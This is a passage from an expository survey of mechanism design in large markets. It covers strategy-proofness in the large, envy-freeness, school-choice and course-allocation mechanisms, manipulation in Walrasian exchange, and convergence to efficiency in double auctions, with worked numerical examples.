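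A market has to grow sixteenfold to halve this limit, whereas a fourfold increase is enough for an envy-free mechanism. The true gain can be much smaller than the limit. Under random serial dictatorship it is zero, because truthful reporting already gets an agent her favourite remaining object.

### Envy-freeness as a constraint on designers

Peter Hammond proved a related result in 1979 for a continuum of agents, where the second sum is exactly zero because no single agent can move the aggregate. According to Hammond's *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*, the incentive-compatible mechanisms in this setting are those that let each agent choose from a set of options that doesn't depend on her own characteristics. If all agents face the same set, none has reason to envy another.

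Jackson and Kremer (2007), in *Envy-freeness and implementation in large economies*, showed that designers of large finite economies can hardly avoid envy-freeness. Suppose that outcomes converge to a limit as the economy grows, and that in the limit Ann prefers what Ben's type gets to what she gets. In a large enough economy, she can report Ben's type, barely move the aggregate, and receive almost exactly what he receives, so honesty is not her best choice. An outcome rule that creates envy among similar agents therefore can't be implemented in a large economy where agents report strategically.

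Jackson and Kremer's theorem has two conditions. The first is that the rule treats agents alike if they have the same type and the same publicly known characteristics. Otherwise, a rule could give everything to one agent because of his name, and the others would envy him but have no reason to lie. The second is that honesty remains optimal for agents who learn the general state of the world, such as whether demand is strong this year. Without this condition, a designer who knows exactly how beliefs vary with types could exploit small differences in beliefs to make agents reveal their types. In 1988, Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean built mechanisms of this sort, which are very sensitive to errors about what agents believe.

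Jackson and Kremer also prove the converse, for private values and goods from which a designer can exclude people. Their mechanism picks about √*n* agents at random, gives each of them a fixed outcome whatever she reports, and uses their reports to estimate the make-up of the population. Everyone else gets what the envy-free rule prescribes for her report, given that estimate. No agent's report affects both the aggregate and her own outcome. Nobody can gain even slightly by lying, although the sampled agents have no reason to be honest either. Córdoba and Hammond (1998), in *Asymptotically Strategy-Proof Walrasian Exchange*, apply a similar idea to trade in goods by splitting the traders into two groups and computing each group's budget constraint from the other group's reports.

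A designer can also keep incentives exact and let other properties be approximate. *The Generalized Random Priority Mechanism with Budgets* describes a mechanism for allocating indivisible goods under which truthful reporting is optimal ex post in a market of any size. The mechanism achieves efficiency and envy-freeness only approximately, as the market grows.

### Letting the mechanism strategise for the agents

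Families who understand the odds in the school lottery will not all be honest. Suppose that two-thirds of them have Ann's preferences, and that the rest value B at 1 and A at 0.1. In the equilibrium of a large district, five-sixths of the families who prefer A apply there, and the other sixth apply to B. The chance of a place is then 30% at A and 37.5% at B. Ann is indifferent between applying to A and applying to B, because her expected value from B is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3, the same as from A.

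Azevedo and Budish's second theorem shows how to reach the same outcome through honest reports. Families report how much they value each school. The mechanism treats the distribution of these reports as a shared prior belief, computes the equilibrium strategies for that belief, and applies to schools on each family's behalf. In the example, it would send Ann's application to A with probability 5/6 and to B with probability 1/6. She gains nothing by pretending to prefer B, since she would then have a 37.5% chance of a place worth 0.8 to her. If half the families instead reported preferring each school, the mechanism would send every application to the family's favourite.

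This resembles the revelation principle, in which a mediator misreports on each agent's behalf. But the mediator must know what the agents believe about one another to choose the right misreports. Azevedo and Budish's *proxy mechanism* infers these beliefs from the reports. If many families lie, the inferred prior still matches the actual reports, so an honest family gets close to the best result available to it.

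The theorem covers any outcome rule that arises from a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for every full-support prior, provided that the rule is *continuous*, meaning that in a large market, outcomes change only slightly when the prior and the distribution of types change slightly. The proxy mechanism needs this because the distribution it infers always differs a little from the true one. Many auctions violate the condition, since a small change in bids can change who wins or make the price jump. In a 2016 working paper, Azevedo and Budish extended the theorem to rules whose jumps are isolated. At a jump, the agents get a mixture of the outcomes that the original mechanism would have produced under nearby priors. They leave open whether requiring honesty sacrifices anything for rules whose jumps are not isolated. Their counterexamples show that the proxy construction can fail for such rules, but some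 other mechanism might work.

The theorem bears on a dispute over school choice. In 2003, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Tayfun Sönmez criticised the Boston mechanism and recommended *deferred acceptance*, in which students apply to their favourite school and each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority. Rejected students then apply to their next choice, and this continues until no rejected student has a school left to apply to. A student can safely rank her true favourite first, because doing so doesn't hurt her chances at schools further down her list. Researchers later replied that students can be better off in equilibrium under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. A proxy mechanism would in principle keep this advantage without families having to work out the odds.

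However, Azevedo and Budish are cautious about recommending this mechanism. Families may find it opaque and may struggle to say how much more they value one school than another, and empirical researchers disagree about the size of the welfare gain. The formal result is also for a simplified Boston mechanism with a single round of applications.

### Which mechanisms pass

Azevedo and Budish use their standard to classify mechanisms that fall short of strict strategy-proofness.

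| Problem | Manipulable in the large | Strategy-proof in the large |
|---|---|---|
| Selling many identical units | Pay-as-bid auction | Uniform-price auction |
| Assigning one object each | Boston mechanism | Probabilistic serial; pseudomarket |
| Assigning several courses each | Bidding points auction; Harvard Business School draft | Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes |
| Matching two sides of a market | Priority matching | Deferred acceptance |

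Double auctions and the Walrasian mechanism, which computes competitive prices from reported preferences, also pass.

The mechanisms on the right for objects and courses have something like prices. In *probabilistic serial*, all agents accumulate chances of getting their favourite object at the same speed, and move on to their next choice when that object runs out. The times at which objects run out serve as prices. In Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser's *pseudomarket*, agents have equal budgets of artificial money and buy chances of getting each object at market-clearing prices. In *approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*, which Eric Budish designed for courses, students buy whole schedules with budgets that differ slightly at random. A student may envy another, but only one with a larger budget.

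In the two course mechanisms on the left, an agent can gain by lying while treating the aggregate as given. In the bidding points auction, students divide a budget of points among courses, and the highest bids win. A student with 90 points who likes three courses equally would honestly bid 30 on each. If the lowest winning bid for each course is 60, she gets nothing, but she could win one course by bidding all 90 points on it.

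The Harvard Business School draft works through the students in a random order that reverses after each round, and gives each student the highest course on her list that still has room. Azevedo and Budish adapt an example from Budish and Estelle Cantillon, which we can give invented course names. Each student needs two courses, and each course has room for two-thirds of the students. The lists divide equally into three kinds:

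- finance, negotiation, marketing, ethics
- negotiation, finance, marketing, ethics
- finance, marketing, ethics, negotiation

Finance fills up in the first round. An honest student who likes negotiation best and finance second gets negotiation and then marketing. If she ranks finance first, she gets finance in the first round and can still get negotiation in the second. She only needs to know which courses are popular, and students usually do.

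Field evidence confirms that people use such opportunities. Azevedo and Budish cite a 2006 study of school assignment in Boston by Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, which found both strategic and naive families. The strategic families ranked a relatively unpopular school high on their lists. The naive families often wasted their top ranks on popular schools they had no chance of getting into, and some ended up with none of the schools they had listed.

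Aradhna Krishna and Utku Ünver found in 2008, using field and laboratory data, that students misreported in the bidding points auction and that this reduced welfare. Budish reported in 2011 that some students got none of the courses they had bid for. Budish and Cantillon compared the rankings that students submitted in the Harvard draft with their true preferences and found that students misreported, often badly. As a group, the students were worse off both than if all had been honest and than if all had misreported optimally. The second comparison is a reason not to rely on Bayes-Nash equilibrium, because these business students failed to find their best strategies.

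Azevedo and Budish found documented harm for every mechanism that fails their test, but they describe the record of those that pass as positive "though incomplete". The labour-market cases are hard to interpret. Some clearinghouses for new doctors used priority matching, which ranks each possible pair by multiplying the two sides' rankings of each other and matches the best-ranked pairs first. Alvin Roth found that these tended to fail, while clearinghouses based on deferred acceptance tended to last. He attributed the difference to *stability*, meaning that no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance is both stable and strategy-proof in the large, and priority matching is neither, so we can't tell from these cases which property mattered.

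### Testing the assumptions

The required market size *n*₀ may depend on the agent's beliefs *m*. In some mechanisms that meet the standard, no size is large enough for all beliefs, because an agent who is nearly certain what the others will report may still expect to gain by lying. The formula for the gain from moving the aggregate shows the same dependence on beliefs, since the limit on that gain grows as types become rarer.

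The theorem doesn't require reports to be independent draws from a known distribution. Agents are often unsure how popular something is in general. A parent, for example, may not know whether A is the favourite of half the families or of two-thirds. The result still holds if the number of possible states is finite and reports are independent given the state, because if lying gains less than ε in each state, it gains less than ε on average. The theorem doesn't cover some other kinds of dependence, such as when friends copy each other's applications.

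Full support excludes beliefs in which an agent's uncertainty does not limit her influence. In some uniform-price auctions, for example, a bidder can still move the price if she is unsure how much her rivals will pay but certain how many units they will ask for. Full support prevents this but is not always necessary, since uncertainty in the region where the outcome changes can be enough.

Azevedo and Budish call their restriction to finitely many types an important limitation in matching markets, where the number of possible partners, and so of possible rankings, grows with the market. Even when the number of types is fixed, it can be too large for the formula to be useful. With ten schools there are 3,628,800 possible rankings. If all are equally likely and 10,000 students apply, the formula's upper bound on the gain is greater than 1, which is useless when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.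 The actual gain may still be tiny, because the assignment may depend on only a few numbers, such as how many students apply to each school. But proving this takes a separate analysis of the mechanism.

Anonymity is easier to relax. Azevedo and Budish allow a fixed number of groups, such as buyers and sellers, or children with and without a sibling at the school. Agents can lie about their preferences but not about their group. Each group still has to grow with the market, so the theorem doesn't cover a market with one large seller.

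Every anonymous voting rule meets the standard, even one that elects the candidate with the fewest votes, because an election gives everybody the same outcome and so nobody envies anybody. Honesty is nearly optimal under these rules only because no single vote makes much difference. To address this weakness, Azevedo and Budish propose a stricter version, which also requires that each type have some false report that is worse than honesty under some distribution, by an amount that doesn't vanish as the market grows. All the mechanisms in the right-hand column of the table meet this requirement, but voting rules don't.

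### Equilibria that survive hindsight

Azevedo and Budish judge incentives before the other reports are known, so they can't guarantee that agents will have no regrets afterwards. Ehud Kalai's theorem on robust equilibria, from *Large Robust Games* (2004), gives such a guarantee under different assumptions.

The theorem depends on a property that Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, calls ex post Nash. It means that no player, after seeing everyone's types and actions, could gain more than ε by changing her own action. Kalai proves that for any ε there are constants *A* and *B*, with *B* less than 1, such that every equilibrium of every *n*-player game in a broad class has this property with probability at least 1 − *AB*ⁿ.

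In Kalai's illustration, players choose between two brands of computer. Each player is either an extrovert (probability 2/3), who wants to match the others, or an introvert (probability 1/3), who wants to differ. In one equilibrium, extroverts choose brand I and introverts choose brand M. With two players, regret is common. For example, two introverts meet with probability 1/9, and each then wishes they had chosen the other brand.

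To extend the example to many players, let an extrovert's payoff be the share of others who chose the same brand, and an introvert's the share who chose the other brand. Players regret their choices only if fewer than half of the others chose brand I. Since the expected share is two-thirds, the probability of that is below one in a thousand with 100 players and below 10⁻²⁴ with 1,000.

Kalai's assumption that payoffs vary continuously with the aggregate can fail when everybody's payoff depends on one player's choice, even if that player is a negligible fraction of the population. Suppose player 1 is an expert who picks the better computer, and everyone else wants to match the expert's choice without knowing what it will be. If the others choose at random, about half of them will regret their choice, no matter how many of them there are.

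Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, identify low *strategic sensitivity* as the crucial condition. It limits how much one player's action can change another player's payoff. In their example, people decide whether to go out during an epidemic, and going out is worth 1 minus the share of others who are out. With *n* people, one person's decision changes another's payoff by at most 1/(*n* − 1). A game can have low sensitivity without being anonymous, and the expert example shows that anonymity alone is not enough.

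Kalai's theorem makes the aggregate predictable but doesn't remove envy, so an equilibrium in which agents lie can still survive hindsight. In the equilibrium of the school lottery, a sixth of the families who prefer A apply to B. When the district publishes the number of applications to each school, the odds will almost certainly be close to what these families expected, so they will have no real reason to wish they had been honest.

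## Exchange economies with many traders

The *Walrasian mechanism* turns the textbook market into a set of rules. Every trader reports how much of each good she would want at every possible set of prices. The mechanism finds prices at which total reported demand equals supply, and gives each trader the bundle she asked for at those prices. If more than one set of prices clears the market, a rule fixed in advance picks one. Watt (2022), in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, notes that designers of real markets routinely compute or approximate such prices.

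An honest trader gets the best bundle she can afford at the announced prices, so a lie can help her only by changing them. A lie usually does change them in a finite economy, where each agent "nearly always has influence over market prices" (Hammond 2004, *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*). This alone does not establish how much she can gain from that influence.

### One trader's best lie

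In an economy with 2*n* traders, *n* own one unit of good *x* each and the other *n* own one unit of good *y* each. Each trader's utility is √(*xy*), where *x* and *y* are the amounts of the two goods she ends up with, so she wants to spend half her wealth on each good, whatever the prices. If everyone reports this truthfully, one unit of *x* trades for one unit of *y*, and everyone ends up with half a unit of each good and a utility of 1/2.

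Now suppose that Ann, who owns *x*, reports that she wants to spend a share α of her wealth on *x*, while everyone else is honest. Let *y* cost 1 and *x* cost *p*. The other *n* − 1 owners of *x* spend *p*/2 each on *y*, Ann spends (1 − α)*p* on it, and the owners of *y* keep half a unit each. Demand for *y* must add up to the *n* units available:

(*n* − 1)*p*/2 + (1 − α)*p* + *n*/2 = *n*, which gives *p* = *n*/(*n* + 1 − 2α).

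When Ann overstates how much she likes *x*, she offers less of it for sale and its price rises. She ends up with α units of *x* and (1 − α)*p* units of *y*.

With one trader on each side, this is very profitable. The owner of *y* spends half his wealth on *x* at any price, so he hands over half a unit of *y* however little he gets for it. Ann can claim to want almost nothing but *x*, keep nearly all of hers, and still collect half a unit of *y*. Her utility rises from 0.5 to almost 0.71. In larger markets her best report is

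α = 1/2 + (*n* − √(*n*² − 1))/2,

or about 1/2 + 1/(4*n*), and it raises her utility by a fraction of about 1/(8*n*²).

| Traders on each side | Ann's best α | Price rise if she reports 0.6 | Utility gain from her best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.634 | 11% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 0.525 | 2.0% | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.5025 | 0.20% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.50025 | 0.020% | 0.00001% |

When the number of traders rises from 10 to 100, the effect of a given lie on the price falls tenfold, but the gain from the best lie falls a hundredfold. If Ann reports 1/2 + ε, the higher price raises her utility by a fraction of about ε/*n*. But she also ends up with more *x* and less *y* than she would like at that price, which lowers her utility by a fraction of about 2ε². The benefit grows in proportion to ε and the loss grows with its square, so only small lies benefit her. The net gain is greatest at ε = 1/(4*n*),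 where the loss cancels half the benefit and leaves 1/(8*n*²). In a bigger market, a given lie moves the price less, and Ann's best lie is also smaller. With ten traders on each side, a report of 0.6 would leave her 1% worse off than reporting truthfully.

### Ways for a market to grow

Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved a general result of this kind. They showed that the amount a consumer can gain by misreporting her demand, given the demand of the rest of the economy, goes to zero in two cases as the number of consumers becomes large. In the first, the economy grows by *replication*, adding exact copies of the existing traders, as in the example. In the second, the mix of traders may change, but the economy must converge to one at which equilibrium prices vary continuously, so that a slight change in the distribution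 of tastes and endowments changes market-clearing prices only slightly.

In a large economy, one trader's report changes the distribution of reports only slightly, so if prices vary continuously with that distribution, the report can move them only slightly.

Watt gives an example in which one buyer can move the price substantially in a market of any size. There are *N* units for sale and *N* buyers. All but one of the buyers want a single unit and would pay up to $1 for it. The last buyer, Beth, wants 2 − *p* units at a price of *p* dollars. If everyone is honest, the price is $1 and each buyer gets one unit. Beth values hers at $1.50, so her surplus is 50 cents. Suppose she instead claims that she wants one unit and would pay at most a cent for it. One unit would then go unsold at any price above a cent, so the price falls to a cent or less. Beth still gets her unit, and her surplus roughly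 triples, whatever the size of *N*.

In the limit of this sequence, where Beth's weight is zero, there is one unit per buyer and every buyer wants exactly one unit at any price below $1, so every price from zero to $1 clears the market. A little extra supply would send the price to zero, and a little extra demand would send it to $1. Beth's single unit is enough to have this effect. She also gives up nothing by lying, because she gets one unit either way, whereas Ann had to accept too much *x*. Beth's lie doesn't harm efficiency, because the same people get the same units and the only change is that the sellers lose almost all their revenue.

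If this market grows by replication, Beth's advantage shrinks quickly toward zero. With *k* copies of the whole market, there are *k* − 1 other buyers with Beth's tastes, and they buy more as the price falls, so she has to buy less herself to lower it. Her best lie is to ask for *k*/(*k* + 1) of a unit at any price. This gains her 1/(2(*k*² − 1)) dollars, or about 17 cents with two copies and half a cent with ten, regardless of how many single-unit buyers each copy contains.

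Córdoba and Hammond show that, among economies with smooth preferences, those in which the selected equilibrium price varies continuously are *generic*. This means that an arbitrarily small change to any economy with smooth preferences can produce one with this property, and further small changes do not undo it. Economies with sudden price jumps are therefore exceptional, but an economy can be close to one of them without having jumps itself. The result also doesn't establish how large a market has to be, which a designer would need to know.

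Watt's own theorems address the size of the market, for traders whose utility is their value for the goods plus their money. How much a lie can move prices depends on how strongly demand responds to them. With a single good, suppose that each of *N* buyers cuts her demand by at least *m* units for every dollar that the price rises. If a lie changes one buyer's purchases by *s* units, the others must make up the difference, and the price moves by at most about *s*/(*mN*). With 1,000 buyers and *m* = 0.01, a lie that changes one buyer's purchases by two units moves the price by at most about 20 cents. For replicated economies, Watt proves that a condition of this kind is necessary as well as sufficient for the price effect to shrink like 1/*N* at every level of supply.

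Average demand can respond to small price changes even when individual buyers don't, if there is enough variety among them. Suppose everyone wants one unit, and values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A buyer can then move the price only across the gap between neighbouring values, which averages about 1/*N*. Watt finds that when preferences are random but average demand responds enough to prices, the greatest gain from lying almost certainly shrinks nearly as fast as 1/*N*, even for a trader who knows everyone else's report. That is faster than the rate of about 1/√*n* that Azevedo and Budish guarantee for envy-free mechanisms in general.

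These bounds allow the liar her ideal bundle at the manipulated price, so they fall more slowly than Ann's gain. They also limit only the size of the gain, and a small gain could in principle come from a big lie. According to Watt, Matthew Jackson showed in 1992 that the best report itself approaches the truth under Postlewaite and Roberts's continuity condition.

### When everybody misreports

So far only one report has changed at a time. A single lie has a tiny effect on each of the other traders, but its total effect on them does not shrink as the market grows. If Ann keeps an extra ε of *x*, the owners of *y* get exactly ε less *x* between them, whether there are ten or a million. Trammell's *Ethical Consumerism* makes the same point about shoppers who give up meat. One shopper's effect on the price vanishes as the economy grows, but her effect on the total supply does not. The effects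 of many lies can therefore add up. If every owner of *x* reported 0.6 while the owners of *y* stayed honest, the price of *x* would be 1.25 in a market of any size.

In equilibrium nobody would go that far. Suppose that traders can report only spending shares, and that everyone on both sides picks her best report given the others'. In the equilibrium with trade, each then claims to want to spend

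α = *n*/(2*n* − 1)

of her wealth on the good she already owns. This is again about 1/2 + 1/(4*n*). The lies on the two sides cancel out in the price, which stays at 1, and their only effect is that people trade too little. Everyone is worse off than if all had been honest, by 5.7% with two traders on each side, 0.14% with ten and 0.001% with a hundred. In a large market the loss is about 1/(8*n*²), the same as the amount Ann gained when she alone was lying.

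Koutsougeras's *Price Taking as the Asymptotic Limit of Strategic Behavior* shows that this pattern extends well beyond one utility function. In his model, traders offer goods and place bids at trading posts, and the price of a good is the total bid divided by the total amount offered. He measures how far a trader is from price-taking by comparing the rate at which she would willingly swap two goods with the rate at which the market swaps them. The two rates are equal for a price-taker and differ by about 1/*n* in the equilibrium above. Koutsougeras proves that the share of traders whose gap exceeds any given size goes to zero in every sequence of equilibria in which all goods trade, provided that individual endowments stay bounded and no good becomes vanishingly scarce per head. The gap goes to zero for every trader, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of traders, under two further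 conditions. Traders' characteristics must stay within a compact set, which rules out ever more extreme tastes, and the average amount of each good on offer must stay above some fixed minimum.

The result depends heavily on that last condition. Suppose that every owner of *x* claims to want only *x*, and every owner of *y* claims to want only *y*. Nobody trades, everybody's utility is zero, and no single trader can do better by telling the truth, because nobody on the other side is offering anything. This is an equilibrium for every *n*, and it is about as far from the competitive outcome as possible. Postlewaite and Schmeidler's warning about games in demand functions, that small individual gains don't guarantee a good outcome, applies here in an extreme form.

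One way to exclude such outcomes is to restrict what traders believe. Jackson and Manelli (1997), *Approximately competitive equilibria in large finite economies*, let a consumer report any demand function that does at least as well as her true one in some situation she finds plausible, without assuming that traders are in equilibrium. They show that, under certain conditions, every market-clearing price and allocation of the reported economy approximates a competitive equilibrium of the true economy as the number of consumers grows. An earlier version, Jackson and Manelli (1994), *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies*, describes the conditions as restrictions on what agents believe about each other's actions.

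Ann's market shows why traders' beliefs need restricting, and that a weak restriction may be enough. If she thinks it plausible that nobody will offer any *y*, then every report does as well as the truth in that situation, so she may report anything. But suppose she is sure that some *y* will be on offer and that the other owners of *x* will offer at least *S* units between them. Then a report can do as well as the truth in some plausible situation only if it lies between 1/2 and 1/2 + 1/(4*S* + 2). With *S* = 100, she can't go above 0.5025. If a thousand owners of *x* all lie as much as this allows, and the owners of *y* are honest, the price of *x* rises by half a percent. Traders don't have to guess correctly what the others will do, as long as they are confident that the market won't be almost empty.

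### Traders who keep their influence

*The efficiency of competitive mechanisms under private information* (Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky, 2007) studies the case that Postlewaite and Roberts's continuity condition excludes, in which some traders may keep a substantial effect on prices however large the economy becomes. It defines a *competitive mechanism* as any rule that turns reports into an equilibrium price and allocation of the reported economy. If that economy has several equilibria, one trader's report could determine which one the mechanism selects. Honest reporting by everyone therefore need not be an equilibrium of the reporting game.

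They nevertheless conclude that, for any desired degree of accuracy, there is a number of traders above which every Bayes-Nash equilibrium of every competitive mechanism leads, with high probability, to an outcome close to a competitive equilibrium of the true economy. Such an outcome is approximately efficient.

Besides private information, the theorem assumes that traders have only finitely many possible types and that there is a small probability that a trader does not behave strategically. The second assumption is the key one. In Ann's market, suppose that there are a thousand traders on each side and that 1% of them, ten on each side, always report honestly. Even if all the other traders claim to want only the good they already have, Ann can trade with the honest ones. By reporting truthfully she gets a utility of about 0.48, compared with zero if she keeps all her *x*, so no trade is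 no longer an equilibrium. If reports are spending shares, the only equilibrium left is the one in which strategic traders report about 0.50025.

Unpredictable behaviour also limits the number of influential traders, which is the quantity Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's approach controls. Suppose each trader independently sends one of two possible reports, each with probability at least 1%. Gradwohl and colleagues' bound then implies that fewer than 20,000 traders, or less than 2% of a market of a million, can have an influence above 0.05 on, say, whether the price exceeds a given level.

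Having finitely many types helps explain why the remaining traders report truthfully. A trader who imitates another type receives the bundle meant for that type. If that bundle is worse for her than her own by some fixed amount at the prevailing prices, her tiny effect on prices can't make up for the loss, so she is better off reporting truthfully. The influential traders may still lie, but there are too few of them to make the reported economy differ much from the true one. They may nevertheless move the market from one competitive price to another, which can greatly change who gets what.

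The assumption that some traders behave non-strategically is plausible, because a few people in any large market may report honestly out of habit or make mistakes. But if nearly everyone is calculating, the market may have to be extremely large before the bound on influential traders becomes useful. The randomness also has to affect traders separately, which rules out a rumour that misleads everybody at once.

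### What exact honesty would cost

Jackson and Barbera (1995), in *Strategy-Proof Exchange*, proved the theorem mentioned earlier, that exchange rules under which honesty is always exactly optimal only let people trade in proportions fixed in advance. Córdoba and Hammond list its conditions. Traders may have any continuous, increasing preferences with a strict taste for mixtures. The rule must hand out exactly the goods people brought, leave nobody worse off than without trade, and treat traders alike. It must also be *non-bossy*, meaning that no trader can change what others get without changing what she gets.

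Suppose the fixed proportion is one unit of *x* for one of *y*, which is ideal for Ann's market. If everyone instead wanted to spend a third of their wealth on *x* and two-thirds on *y*, the market-clearing price of *x* would be half a unit of *y*. At the fixed rate, each owner of *x* would want to sell two-thirds of a unit and each owner of *y* would want to buy only one-third, so the rule would have to limit each seller to one-third. If utility is *x*^(1/3)*y*^(2/3), dividing the same goods differently could make everyone about 5% better off, whether there are two traders or a million.

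A rule that adjusted the rate to these tastes would do better, but it would have to respond to how much people want to trade, which would give them a reason to overstate or understate that amount. A strategy-proof rule can use only the directions in which people want to trade. The number of fixed proportions it can allow grows with the population. But, as Córdoba and Hammond explain, the set of possible allocations also gains dimensions, and a collection of straight lines never comes close to filling it. These rules therefore stay inefficient even in the limit.

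Requiring full efficiency instead can force a strategy-proof rule to be dictatorial. In *Strategy-proofness and Pareto-efficiency in quasi-linear exchange economies*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2014) study a class of preferences in which utility is linear in one of the goods. They show that, for any number of agents, an efficient and strategy-proof rule must be dictatorial if it is also non-bossy and satisfies a mild continuity condition. With two agents, the rule must be dictatorial even without those last two conditions.

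Córdoba and Hammond see this as a puzzle about the continuum. With infinitely many negligible traders, the Walrasian mechanism is efficient, treats everyone alike and is exactly strategy-proof. Yet Jackson and Barbera's theorem implies that no sequence of exactly strategy-proof finite rules with the properties above approaches it.

The two-group scheme described earlier gets around the theorem by giving up non-bossiness and equal treatment. Each half of the traders faces prices computed from the other half's reports. The two sets of prices differ slightly by chance, so purchases and sales don't match. The mismatch typically grows like the square root of the number of traders, and one designated trader, the *balancing agent*, has to absorb it.

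To protect the balancing agent from a ruinous loss, the mechanism charges everyone else small fees and adjusts prices slightly. These corrections shrink as the market grows, but more slowly than 1/√*n*, so their total eventually exceeds the mismatch. With 10,000 traders, for example, a fee of 0.025 units each would raise about 250 units, more than enough to cover a shortfall of 100. If the balancing agent would still prefer not to trade, the mechanism cancels all trade.

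Only that cancellation still gives traders an opportunity for manipulation. A trader who foresees it might misreport to prevent it, but the probability that she has the chance goes to zero as the number of traders grows. Córdoba and Hammond conjecture that, for general preferences, no exactly strategy-proof mechanism can approach the Walrasian outcome if participation is voluntary and the goods handed out match the goods brought, even if the mechanism may treat traders differently.

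## Double auctions with many buyers and sellers

It is hard to say how much trade a given amount of misreporting destroys in a general exchange economy. The answer is much more precise if traders deal in a single indivisible good, each owns or wants at most one unit, and utility is value plus money. This market extends the earlier bargaining game between one seller and one buyer to *m* of each, and theorists have solved for its equilibrium directly.

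### How the auction works

In the *k-double auction*, the sellers write down asks and the buyers write down bids, all at the same time. The auctioneer sorts the 2*m* offers from lowest to highest. There are *m* items, and they should end up with the *m* traders who made the highest offers, some of whom are sellers keeping what they own. Call the *m*-th lowest offer *L* and the next one up *H*. Any price between *L* and *H* clears the market, and the auctioneer sets

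price = (1 − *k*)*L* + *kH*,

where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 fixed in advance. Buyers who bid *H* or more buy at this price, and sellers who asked *L* or less sell at it.

Suppose three buyers bid 9, 7 and 4 dollars, and three sellers ask 2, 5 and 8. The sorted list is 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, so *L* is 5 and *H* is 7. Two items change hands, at 6 dollars if *k* is 1/2 and at 7 if *k* is 1. Most stock exchanges open trading in a similar way, according to *Price Discovery Using a Double Auction* (Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis, 2015). The exchanges collect orders until an announced time and then execute them together at a market-clearing price.

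Satterthwaite and Williams (1989), in *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction*, study the version with *k* = 1, where the price is always *H*. A seller in this version has no reason to lie. The seller who asked 5 gets 7, and would still get 7 if he asked 6.50. If he asked 7.50, his ask would raise the price to 7.50, but he would keep his item. The buyer who bid 7 could gain by bidding less, because her bid sets the price. If she had bid 6, she would have paid 6.

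With *k* = 0 the roles are reversed, so buyers are honest and sellers overstate their costs. Each side is honest only if the price is set at the end of the interval that its own successful offers can't move. The two sides need different ends, so no single price makes everybody honest.

### Saving on the price or losing the trade

In the *k* = 1 auction, a buyer with value *v* gets an item if her bid *b* beats at least *m* of the other 2*m* − 1 offers. If it beats exactly *m*, her bid is *H* and she pays it. If it beats more, another offer sets the price.

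As with one buyer and one seller, a slightly higher bid may win her a trade that earns *v* − *b*, or may just raise the price of one she would have made anyway. Let *g*(*b*) be the probability density of the offer she has to beat, evaluated at *b*, and let *M*(*b*) be the probability that her bid sets the price. At her best bid the two effects cancel:

(*v* − *b*) *g*(*b*) = *M*(*b*).

To solve this, suppose that all values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that everyone else is honest. When her bid sets the price, exactly *m* of the others' offers lie below *b*, and each of these is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *b*. The chance that the highest of them lies within a tiny distance ε of *b* is *m*ε/*b*. So *g*(*b*) is *m*/*b* times *M*(*b*), and the condition reduces to

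*v* − *b* = *b*/*m*, or *b* = *mv*/(*m* + 1).

Satterthwaite and Williams show that the same bid remains optimal when the other buyers also follow this formula, so following it is an equilibrium. A buyer with a value of 0.9 bids 0.60 with two traders on each side, 0.82 with ten and 0.89 with a hundred.

The probability of setting the price, *M*(*b*), cancels out of the answer. It falls quite slowly as the market grows. For a bid of 0.5 it is about 1/√(π*m*), or 5.6% with a hundred traders on each side, which is also the influence of one voter in an electorate of 200. Shading falls faster because a larger market has more offers close to the price, so shading by a given amount becomes more likely to lose a buyer the item, relative to the chance that it saves her money. With a hundred traders on each side, a buyer with a value of 0.5 shades by about 0.005, which raises her expected profit by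 only about 0.00014.

When values are not spread evenly, the same calculation with honest rivals gives *v* − *b* = *F*(*b*)/(*m f*(*b*)), where *F*(*b*) is the probability that a trader's value is below *b* and *f*(*b*) is the density of values at *b*. A buyer shades her bid more where *f*(*b*) is small, because few traders have values close enough to overtake her bid when she lowers it.

Satterthwaite and Williams prove that shading is at most a constant divided by *m* in every equilibrium in which sellers are honest and buyers share a strategy. The proof uses only the sellers' asks, which are spread over the whole range whatever the buyers do. A buyer who bids far below her value could therefore profit by raising her bid past nearby asks, and rival buyers near her bid would only add to this incentive. The bound is loose, and the constant depends on the buyer's value *v*. With evenly spread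 values, it is *v*(2 − *v*)/(1 − *v*). At *v* = 0.5 the bound is about three times the actual shading, and at *v* = 0.9 it exceeds the buyer's value when there are fewer than eleven traders on each side.

Steven Williams extended the result to unequal numbers of buyers and sellers, where the constant is divided by the smaller of the two numbers. A large total number of traders does not by itself make bids nearly truthful. For example, a lone buyer who faces a thousand honest sellers still bids half her value, though she loses little by doing so because there are so many low asks.

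Larger markets also have fewer strange equilibria. With one buyer and one seller, some equilibria of the split-the-difference auction have bids that rise in steps, so that buyers with quite different values bid the same amount. With two or more traders on each side, no equilibrium has such a step where trade is possible. This is because several buyers might bid the same amount and have to draw lots for too few items, and any of them could avoid the lottery by bidding a cent more.

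### Why the loss shrinks with the square of the market

Satterthwaite and Williams proved their result only for *k* = 0 and *k* = 1, where one side is honest. For values of *k* in between, traders on both sides can affect the price at which they trade, and all of them misreport. Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994) extended the result to these values in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*. In any equilibrium, traders misreport by O(1/*m*), or at most a constant times 1/*m* in large markets. The inefficiency is O(1/*m*²), so doubling the number of traders cuts the loss to about a quarter.

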